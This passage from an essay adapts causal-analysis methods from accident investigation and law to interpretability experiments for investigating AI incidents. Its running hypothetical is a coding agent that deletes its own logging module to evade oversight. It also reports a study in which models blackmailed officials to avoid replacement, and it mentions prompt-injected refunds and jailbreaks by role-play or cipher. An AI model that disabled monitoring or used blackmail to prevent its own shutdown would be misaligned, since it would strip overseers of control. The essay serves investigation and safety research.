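Suppose a circuit in the coding agent's model connects the surveillance pattern to the delete command. The agent deletes the logging module when this circuit, a prompt asking for faster tests and write access to the module are all present, but not if any one of them is missing. An engineer tidying the code base could also have deleted the module without any of the three. The circuit, the prompt and the write access are therefore each an INUS condition of the deletion, and the definition doesn't rank the circuit above the other two.

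Mackie chooses between them by asking what comparison the investigator has in mind, which he calls the causal field. The meaning of "What causes influenza?" depends on whether the comparison covers all human beings or only people who already have the virus in their surroundings. If the investigator compares the agent with other companies' agents that had the same access, the circuit may have made the difference, but if the comparison is with the same agent in a locked-down code base, the permission made the difference.

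Mackie also assumes that some set of conditions guarantees the result. When a model samples its output at random, an investigator could find such a set only by including the random numbers, which nobody can correct, among the causes.

### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Ladkin's accident method, Why-Because Analysis, turns similar ideas into a procedure. The analyst draws a graph with an arrow from each factor to each of its effects, then applies two tests, which Sanders describes in *Why-Because Analysis*. The counterfactual test applies to one arrow at a time, and the factor counts as a necessary causal factor if the effect could not have occurred without it. The causal sufficiency test applies to all the factors behind one effect: "Does the effect necessarily occur, if all listed causes are present?" If it doesn't, the list is missing at least one cause.

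Sanders's example is a collision in which an interurban train ran into the Indian Pacific, an Australian long-distance train. The Indian Pacific was delayed at the end of a block of track, the interurban train entered the same block, and the interurban train failed to stop when its driver saw the train ahead. Each of these was necessary for the collision, and together they were sufficient. An analyst who left out the failure to stop would notice the omission when testing for sufficiency, because a train can enter an occupied block and still stop in time.

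A factor at the far end of the graph may not have been necessary for the accident, even if every arrow passes both tests. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The boulder wasn't necessary for the hiker's survival, since the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, because many parallel paths connect one layer to another. The ATSB's chains of probable links grow weaker with every link, but the hiker example shows that a factor can be unnecessary even when every link is certain. An investigator who has traced a delete command to a tendency, and the tendency to a choice of training data, still has to check whether different data would have prevented the deletion.

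Interpretability researchers also call circuits sufficient, but in a different sense. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested their 26-head circuit for indirect object identification by knocking out all the other attention heads, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The full model scored the right name 3.56 logits above the wrong one on average. The circuit alone came within 0.46 logits of that margin, or 87 percent of the full model's performance.

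The 26 heads would fail as a list of causes in Sanders's sense, because the right answer also depended on the prompt and on the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task. A sufficient circuit reproduces a behaviour on a chosen set of prompts while the researcher neutralises a chosen part of the rest of the model, whereas a sufficient set of causes guarantees the event in the world. For the deleted logging module, that set would have to include the write permission, which no experiment confined to the model's internals would reveal.

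A set of causes can also pass the sufficiency test and teach us nothing. For example, the model's complete weights, the exact text and the random numbers together guarantee the deletion. Mackie's requirement that no member of the group be redundant keeps a list of causes informative, but circuits often fail it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a group of six neurons linked to the pattern of "an" plus a vowel. It tests all 64 combinations of keeping or removing each of the six, with most other neurons in the same layers switched off. KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities match the originals, was 4.56 with none of the six neurons and 0.06 with all of them. Keeping only one particular neuron reduced it to 0.68, and adding a second reduced it to 0.07, so the remaining four made almost no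 difference. However, some of those four could partly make up for the strongest neuron when it was missing.

### When something else would have done it

Mackie's fourth claim requires that nothing else capable of producing the result was present, but language models often contain other components that could produce it. Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the right name into the output, which they called "name movers". When they knocked out all three at once to check whether they had missed any others, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had apparently taken over the copying. The researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence after the knockout "backup name movers".

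Under a strict but-for test, the name movers would not count as a cause, since the model finds the right name without them. That seems wrong, and a standard example from the philosophy of causation shows why. As Mueller retells it, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks land together, each was enough to break the bottle, and philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock lands first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, and they call this preemption. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption.

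Whether a case is overdetermination or preemption affects what belongs in an incident report. If two mechanisms produced the harmful output together, both are causes of it. If one produced it while the other was only a backup, the backup was not a cause. Anyone trying to prevent a recurrence still needs to know about the backup, because removing only the active mechanism may change very little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem about responsibility, asking whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact model or the one that compensates when the first is removed. An explanation of a past event should identify the component that acted.

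A cause outside the model can pass the but-for test even when redundant mechanisms inside the model fail it. Mackie imagines a cricket team whose wicket-keeper is also a good batsman. An injury keeps him from batting, and his substitute behind the wicket drops a vital catch. The loss of his batting and the dropped catch would each have lost the match alone, so neither passes the but-for test. The injury passes because it led to both. A prompt that triggers both a mechanism and its backup is like the injury. An investigator may therefore get a clear answer by deleting a line of the prompt, even when ablating the mechanism would not give one.

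Wang and colleagues guessed that backups were a product of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found the same compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout. When they removed an attention layer from the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Compensation was widespread but incomplete. It varied greatly from token to token for the same head and sometimes overshot, so that the model predicted better without the head. An average over thousands of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how much compensation hid a head's effect in one incident, so investigators would have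 to measure it on the text of that incident.

Some circuits may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a circuit for the concept of animacy and repeating the search on the rest of the model. The second search found no strong, compact replacement, but it could have missed a much more diffuse one or one that works on different prompts.

Backups are hard to find because they may do nothing until the main mechanism is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method measures each component's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main mechanism, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. On GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers reduced a margin of 2.57 by 0.28.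 Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. So the method seems to detect the backups of a particular mechanism and not just signs of general damage. An investigator has to know the main mechanism already to use the method.

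Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that dormant components switch on at all. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each, the core, carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal they turned it down in steps. At a dose λ of 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it carried no information about the verdict, and at −1 it had the value that the opposite statement would have given it. Across that range, the contribution of a typical component *r* further along followed a straight line:

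*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to results at three doses, and these predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. A component that switched on to replace the core would instead have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 81 components they could test, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. A typical counterweight works against the verdict while the core is at full strength, works against it less as the signal weakens, and eventually supports it. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Rushing and Nanda had thought that no single rule was likely to explain the compensation.

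If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some "backups" are counterweights that opposed the output all along. Their evidence covers a narrow range of tasks, and they chose components with a readable connection to truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere. Whether a component was dormant or a counterweight, an investigator shouldn't list it as a cause of the incident merely because it sustained the behaviour after an ablation.

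### Testing components in groups

Investigators can remove several components together if removing one proves little. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) concerns models that process images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads that promote the learned answer changed the model's answer in some of these cases. In 85.5 percent of the cases where the answer changed, ablating any single head would not have changed it. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3 percent, and a single head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

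Removing one head still narrowed the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads resemble votes for a motion that needs seven and gets nine, so that no single vote is necessary or sufficient for it to pass.

Courts have long dealt with causes like these. *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) describes the belief that the but-for test is the law's only test of factual causation as a common misconception. Case law also recognises as causes some factors that were neither necessary nor sufficient, as the UK Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). The article proposes an "extended but-for test" to cover these factors, and proposes keeping causation separate from questions of remedy and loss.

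Wang and colleagues used a comparable idea to decide which heads belonged in their circuit. For each head *v*, they looked for a set *K* of other heads whose removal would make *v* matter. If *F* is the average preference for the right name and *C* is the circuit, they wanted this difference to be large:

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

In the committee example, *K* would be two of the nine supporters. Without them, the motion has exactly the seven votes it needs, so each remaining vote is decisive. Every head in the circuit made some difference on this test, although for some heads the difference was only about 1 percent of the original preference. Used without restriction, the test would also classify a dormant backup as a cause, because the backup becomes decisive once the name movers are removed. An incident investigator would have to limit the test to components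 that promoted the outcome in the original run.

Group tests also show that the connections needed to reproduce a behaviour can differ from those that must be removed to prevent it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections in a circuit into three types of gate. An AND gate works only when all its inputs are present, an OR gate works when any of them is, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour includes every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. To stop the behaviour with the fewest removals, a researcher must cut every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. The circuit that best demonstrates how the agent deletes its monitor may therefore be a poor guide to what the developer should remove. The prompt, the permission and the circuit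 together act like an AND gate, so withdrawing the permission is enough to prevent the deletion.

Most search methods start from a normal run and damage connections, which tends to miss part of each OR gate. Chen and colleagues recommend also starting from a run on altered text and restoring connections. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the circuits they found this way did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by the usual method, although the new circuits reproduced the behaviour no better. In the name task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads doing the same job, as one would expect of backups.

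Testing every group soon becomes impractical. Six neurons have 64 subsets, but 21 heads have about two million and 26 heads have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues therefore had to test a sample, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. The differences were small when they chose heads at random or removed whole classes of heads. When they searched deliberately for bad cases, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original preference. This showed that the circuit was incomplete even with the backups included.

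The amount of this redundancy probably depends on the incident. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected neuron groups in three model families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. An agent that deletes its monitor in 30 of 100 replays looks more like an unsure model than a confident one.

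### Calculating how likely a factor was to matter

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues restate two definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that replace yes-or-no answers with probabilities. The probability of necessity is the probability that, in a case where the factor was present and the outcome happened, the outcome would not have happened without the factor. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that, in a case where both were absent, adding the factor would have produced the outcome. When an investigator applies the ATSB's 66 percent standard to a but-for claim, the standard is a threshold for the probability of necessity.

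In the simulations behind Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models with harmless business goals learned that they were about to be replaced, and some blackmailed company officials to prevent it. Hopman and colleagues examined an instruction in a similar prompt that told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 percent to 18 percent, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

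No run can happen both with and without the instruction, so these rates don't reveal exactly how many blackmails depended on it. They do limit the possibilities. Imagine 100 runs, sorted by what each would do in both versions:

| With the instruction | Without it | Runs, if as few as possible depend on it | Runs, if as many as possible depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Blackmail | 18 | 4 |
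| Blackmail | No blackmail | 68 | 82 |
| No blackmail | Blackmail | 0 | 14 |
| No blackmail | No blackmail | 14 | 0 |

The second row contains the runs that depended on the instruction. With the instruction, 86 runs end in blackmail. At most 18 of those would have ended in blackmail without it, so at least 68 depended on it. Without the instruction, 82 runs end without blackmail. These include every run in the second row, so at most 82 runs depended on the instruction. The probability of necessity is the second row's share of the 86 blackmail runs, which is between 68/86 (0.79) and 82/86 (0.95). The probability of sufficiency is the second row's share of the 82 runs without blackmail, which is at least 68/82 (0.83).

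For any factor, if *p*₁ is the rate with it and *p*₀ the lower rate without it, the limits are:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

sufficiency ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

The calculation assumes that the two batches of runs differed only in the instruction and that the blackmail under investigation is typical of its batch. It also treats both rates as exact. If each came from 100 runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the lower limit of 0.79 would run from about 0.68 to 0.86. An investigator who assumes that the instruction never prevents blackmail can set the third row to zero, which gives single values of 0.79 for necessity and 0.83 for sufficiency. Reusing the same random numbers in both versions wouldn't remove the need for that assumption, because the pairing of runs would depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

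Watson and colleagues also use the name "probability of necessity" for a simpler quantity, the share of cases with the outcome that also had the factor. With equal numbers of runs in the two versions, this share would be 86 out of 104, or 0.83. With ten times as many runs without the instruction, it would be 86 out of 266, or 0.32, even though the model had not changed. Anyone who gives such a figure in an incident report needs to say which definition they used.

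By Pearl's definition, the instruction was probably a but-for cause of any given instance of blackmail. It was sufficient only in combination with the rest of the scenario, including the threat of replacement, so in Mackie's terms it was one of a group of conditions. Without the instruction, 18 percent of runs still ended in blackmail. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes a reply to critics of a line in the prompt from Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the Anthropic study: "the behavior persists despite removing this line". The line could still have caused most of the blackmail. The result also doesn't establish a motive. The Alignment Forum post cites a separate finding, by Macar and colleagues, that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

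The lower limit on necessity is 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, so a factor is certain to meet the 66 percent standard only if removing it cuts the rate to 34 percent of its former level or less. In the blackmail case, the rate would have to fall to 29 percent or less. A smaller cut may leave the question open. In the earlier example, suppressing the surveillance pattern cut the deletions from 30 in 100 to 20, so necessity could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. If removing a factor cuts the rate from 90 percent to 50, necessity is between 0.44 and 0.56, and the factor certainly fails the standard.

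The same calculation applies to an ablated circuit. Suppose the coding agent deletes the logging module in 30 percent of replays, and in 27 percent when researchers ablate either one of two circuits alone. When they ablate both, the rate drops to 3 percent. Each circuit alone has a guaranteed necessity of only 0.10, while the pair has 0.90. The investigator can list the pair as one factor, provided that the ablation removed those circuits and did nothing else that would have stopped the deletion. This condition is much harder to meet inside a model than in a prompt, where researchers can see exactly which words they removed.

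## What interventions inside a model can establish

A researcher who removes an attention head from a running model has to choose numbers to replace its output, because later layers still need input there. That choice affects the result. Most other experiments on a model's internals also compare what the model computed with what it computes after one particular change, so their conclusions are about that change.

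### Ablation

The crudest method, zero ablation, sets a component's output to zero, which may be far from its usual value. Suppose an attention head adds nearly the same vector to the activations for every text. The later layers will have adapted to that vector during training, so removing it can disrupt them even though the head carried no information about the text.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps the constant part and removes only what was specific to the current text, but the conclusion depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences, so the averages still reflected the form of the sentence. A head that only helped the model recognise that form would have looked irrelevant.

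Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another text, drawn at random, and repeats the experiment with many texts. The model actually computed each of these replacements, whereas it often never computes the average. However, the replacements also carry information from the other text, such as a different name, which can itself shift the model's output.

In each case the researcher measures how much the output changes, for example in logits or in how often some behaviour occurs. A large change shows that the output depended on the difference between the original value and its replacement. A small change is harder to interpret, because a backup attention head may have compensated.

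### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run that differs in one known way. In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, the correct next word is "Mary". The researcher might change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct next word. The score is again the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The values below are invented and are for a single attention head.

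| Text | Source of the head's activation | Score | Favoured name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original run | 3.0 | Mary |
| Altered | Altered run | −2.0 | John |
| Altered | Original run | 1.0 | Mary |
| Original | Altered run | 2.5 | Mary |

The scores of the two unpatched runs differ by 5.0 logits. Copying the head's activation from the original run into the altered one raises the score by 3.0, or 60 percent of the gap, and changes the favoured name. This test, which researchers call denoising, shows here that the head carries enough information to change the answer.

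Copying in the other direction, called noising, lowers the score by only 0.5, or 10 percent of the gap. At a temperature of 1, "Mary" is still about 12 times as likely as "John", down from 20 times. The model would almost certainly have given the same answer without this head's information, presumably because other heads carry it too.

A researcher who had run only the denoising experiment might have reported that the head caused the answer. Incident investigators mostly need noising, because the but-for test starts from the event that happened and changes one thing. Denoising starts from a harmless run and adds something from the harmful one, which shows what a mechanism can do, as the engine tests did in the Cessna case.

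### Steering, causal scrubbing and attribution graphs

Steering replaces the activation vector *h* at some position with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a feature's direction. The researcher varies α and measures how the behaviour changes. A steady change shows that *v* can control the behaviour, but not that the model uses *v* without the intervention. The direction may mix several concepts, and it may affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

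Steering can also have unintended effects. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) compared the texts that models wrote with the texts they would have written after an intervention, and found that interventions aimed at gender altered unrelated completions. If steering stops the coding agent from deleting the logging module, investigators still have to check whether it has also stopped much of the agent's other behavior.

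Causal scrubbing tests a written hypothesis about what each component contributes. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain attention head passes on only which name occurred twice. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence that repeats the same name but has a different place and gift. If the model performs as well as before across many such replacements, the details left out of the hypothesis don't matter much on average, though other hypotheses might pass the same test.

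The attribution graph method, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, begins without changing the model. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the calculations of the model's MLP layers using features that people can label. For one prompt and one output token, they hold the attention patterns from that run fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributed directly to later features and to the token's logit. They draw the larger contributions as arrows.

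The graph describes a single run, so it comes closer to answering an investigator's question than an average over thousands of prompts does. But its arrows describe the second network, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and they do not show why the attention heads attended where they did. An arrow is therefore a hypothesis until someone changes the feature in the original model and observes the predicted effect.

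### An average effect and a single event

In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such findings using Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is association, which concerns whether A tends to occur with B. The middle rung is intervention, which concerns whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next.

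The main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that information about refusal is present in that layer. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, they can say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result is enough to call the layer *the* refusal mechanism. When somebody has talked the model into complying, an incident report needs to answer the counterfactual question of what change to the activations would have made it refuse that particular prompt.

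An intervention's average effect isn't enough to establish whether it would have changed a particular incident. Suppose 100 prompts have got past a model's refusals, 60 by asking it to play a role and 40 by writing the request in a cipher. Researchers change an activation, and the model then refuses all 60 role-play prompts but none of the cipher prompts. The average effect is 60 percent, but the change would have made no difference to an incident that involved a cipher.

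An average effect of zero can also be misleading, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If an intervention turns 20 refusals into compliance and 20 cases of compliance into refusals, the refusal rate doesn't change, although 40 outcomes depended on the activation.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their reason is that Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps, and ordinary patching performs only the second:

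1. Work out from the observed event what the hidden background conditions must have been.
2. Change the one factor.
3. Calculate the result with the background conditions held fixed.

Very little about a stored model is hidden from an investigator, whereas an air crash investigator has to infer conditions such as the pilot's attention and the exact wind over the wing. Joshi and colleagues consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had contained the activations from "The Colosseum is in". Apart from rounding and the random draw of a token, nothing in the model's internal state beyond the recorded activations determined the original answer. An investigator who has the text, the weights and the random numbers can therefore put in the Colosseum activations, run the rest of the model and read the new answer.

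So their claim seems too pessimistic about changes to activations, but it is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts. We can compute what the model would have done if a particular vector had been different. But to work out what it would have done if it had not regarded the module as surveillance, somebody first has to establish which vector corresponds to not regarding it that way.

### Replaying the run

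Exact replay requires more than storing the prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, which may change the rest of the run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that storing the random seed controls only the randomness of sampling. Preventing the numerical differences requires software whose results don't depend on the batch.

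According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab built such software by rewriting the operations that made outputs vary. It produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but was less efficient. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that a model running on a local machine and handling one request at a time can replay exactly from a stored seed. After an incident on a busy public service, the developer may have no record of which requests were batched together.

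Investigators can avoid much of this trouble by feeding the recorded text back into the model. Because the log already contains the sampled tokens, they can recompute the activations at the moment of the delete command without reproducing the random draws. The random numbers matter only for what the agent would have written after the change.

To work out which token the model would have produced after an intervention, the investigator also has to know how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the next token will be "edit", "delete" or "stop", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One common procedure lays the probabilities end to end, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. "Delete" covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8 before the intervention and from 0.6 to 0.9 after it.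 If the recorded number was 0.55, the software picked "delete", but it would have picked "edit" after the intervention.

If the programmer had listed "delete" first, it would have covered the range from 0 to 0.3 both before and after the intervention, so every number that originally gave "delete" would still have given it. The order of the list therefore determines whether the deletion depended on the intervention, even though the probability of deletion was 30 percent throughout.

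Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two descriptions of a model can predict the same effect for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They propose a standard rule, the Gumbel-max method, which adds a separate random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. If nobody stored the random numbers, their method can infer a plausible set from the text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same rule and describes a useful property: the replay keeps the original token unless some other token has become more likely relative to it. In the example, "edit" could replace "delete", but "stop" could not.

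In a real incident, the deployed software determines which rule applies, so the counterfactual question has an answer, but that answer may be of little use. An extra space in the prompt would shift the logits slightly, and over thousands of tokens this could easily change which token is drawn at some point and alter the rest of the session. The absence of that space could then pass the but-for test without making deletions any more common, like the late train in the ATSB's example. Investigators who replay a run with the same random numbers should therefore also report how the intervention changes the deletion rate over many runs with new random numbers.

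### Which replacement to use

Rates depend on the replacement value as well. Suppose again that the agent deletes the module in 30 of 100 replays, and that investigators replace the surveillance pattern in three ways, with these invented results:

| Replacement for the pattern | Deletions in 100 replays | Share of deletions that must have depended on the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 93 percent |
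| Average over ordinary coding sessions | 12 | 60 percent |
| Value from a session in which the module was a cache | 22 | 27 percent |

Only the zero replacement is certain to meet the ATSB's standard of 66 percent. It is also the least trustworthy of the three, since an agent with a damaged model may delete less only because it has stopped writing working commands. Investigators could check for this by testing whether the agent still completes other tasks.

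The average compares this session with typical sessions, while the cache compares the agent's response to a monitor with its response to some other module that slows the tests. Neither is the one correct choice. Choosing between them is another case of choosing what Mackie calls a causal field, and for a report about evading oversight the comparison with the cache seems more relevant. An investigator who tries several replacements and reports only the one with the largest effect misleads the reader.

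### States the model never enters

A replacement can also put the model into a state that no real text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with simple geometry how this happens. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class of input fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of one into the other gives (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

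√(*r*² + *r*²) = 1.41*r*

The patched point is well outside the disc, although each coordinate came from a natural point. They proved a similar result for nearly every shape, and found that three common techniques moved activations away from the natural range in real models.

The movement is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix *W*, and the unnatural part *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* and the layer's output is the same. In other cases, *v* activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The model may then produce the output the researcher predicted through a mechanism that played no part in the original run.

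Researchers disagree about which methods carry this risk. Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among methods that create unnatural states on purpose, while Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describe its resampling as a way to avoid them. Both descriptions can be right, because each activation that scrubbing inserts comes from a real text, but the combination may not occur in any text.

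Liu and Chen also measured how well researchers can detect the problem. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions could activate them. Liu and Chen could then turn the pathways off again to tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

Two common measures of how far altered activations lie from natural ones were tested in a task about choosing "he" or "she". Both did worse than guessing at distinguishing genuine interventions from those that worked through a planted pathway. The planted-pathway interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did.

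This weakens an otherwise sensible check. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports patching a model at two neighbouring positions in the text. The activations at both positions pointed in nearly the same direction as the undisturbed ones, but patching restored 24.3 percent of the model's stated confidence at one and none at the other. The contrast is good evidence that the effect wasn't general disruption, but it doesn't rule out a specific pathway that the model would not normally use.

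Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron after the intervention back into the range it occupies in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The test worked well when a planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their activations was unnatural.

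The risk also depends on how the researcher chose the intervention. Some methods use an algorithm to search for a direction in the activations that produces the desired answer. When the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range on the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of the successes from such a search relied mainly on the planted pathway, because it was an easier route to the answer than the model's own.

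The results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen had kept from using the most obvious directions. In one model, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task showed this warning sign. But the test would have missed almost all of the subtler pathways, so the low figures are weak evidence against them.

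Interventions that a team specifies in advance, such as patching in the activations from a matched session, are better suited to an investigation. If the team instead searches for a direction that stops the deletion, it will probably find one, but that direction may have had no role in the incident.

### From one token to an agent's action

The patching example had one output token and two candidate answers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from similarly narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings are still largely unknown. An agent's failure can build up over a long session, and the relevant computation can be spread over many components and positions in the text.

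Part of the difficulty is that small probabilities accumulate. Suppose the agent reaches 180 points in a session at which it could decide to delete the module, and the probability is 0.2 percent at each. The chance that it deletes the module at least once is

1 − 0.998¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.30

An ablation that halves the probability of deletion at every point lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point each time, which a study of single tokens could easily miss. Yet it cuts deletions from 30 in 100 sessions to about 16. An ablation that makes deletion impossible only at the point where the agent chose it would have stopped the deletion at that moment. But the agent could still choose deletion at the 179 other points, so the rate would still be about 30 percent.

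Investigators may also examine the wrong token. Shah describes a customer-service agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it and then issues the refund. The command that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision. Similarly, the coding agent may have written "remove the logging module" in its plan thousands of tokens before the delete command. A circuit for the delete command might then be one the model ordinarily uses to turn plans into commands. Ablating it would prevent the deletion but would also disrupt a lot of useful work.

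Shah proposes a way to find the decisive step in an agent's run. The software keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, resamples that step from the same model, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run. Resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples every later step, including the decisive one, so the early step appears to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference, after which the agent is committed to the outcome.

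This rule picks out a single step, which is wrong when two steps cause a failure only together. In such cases, the method averages each step's effect over many combinations of kept and redrawn steps. In an artificial test where two of three steps had to go wrong together to cause a failure, it assigned effects of 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and almost none to the third, compared with a true total of 0.91.

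Shah tested the method only on small artificial cases with known answers, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects. An investigator would need a sealed copy of the code base, since the agent would otherwise delete the real module again.

Even after locating the step, the investigator has to trace causes through both the activations and the text. Activations produce the sentence in the plan, the sentence becomes part of the input, and new activations then turn it into a command. The written plan is often easier to intervene on than the activations. If removing one sentence from the plan prevents the deletion in nearly every replay, the investigator can focus interpretability work on what made the model write that sentence, which is much shorter than the whole session.

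### Stating the assumptions

Each of these experiments supports a causal conclusion only if certain conditions hold, which Lin and Liu (2026) call identification assumptions in *Position* (not the paper on Pearl's ladder). For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the chosen components account for all the relevant pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. A strong patching result doesn't establish any of these.

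Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with caveats. Only one person coded the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the practice is.

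The audit also seems severe in places. It records no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have proved the paper's claim wrong, although the team had searched for sets of attention heads on which their circuit and the full model disagreed, and had published the sets with the largest disagreement.

In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. This result means little, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would not contain such a section.

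Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5 percent, readers could take the language to mean more than the method had shown. Typically, researchers had patched some activations and then described the result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. Excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrasing reduces the figure to 47 percent. A language model did the main coding, and other models checked it with moderate agreement. The coding ignored hedges such as "may", so it measures what a hurried reader could conclude rather than what the researchers believed. This matters for incident reports because many people will read them hurriedly.

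Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule modelled on economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state what the claim depends on. A paper that uses causal language would have to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association.
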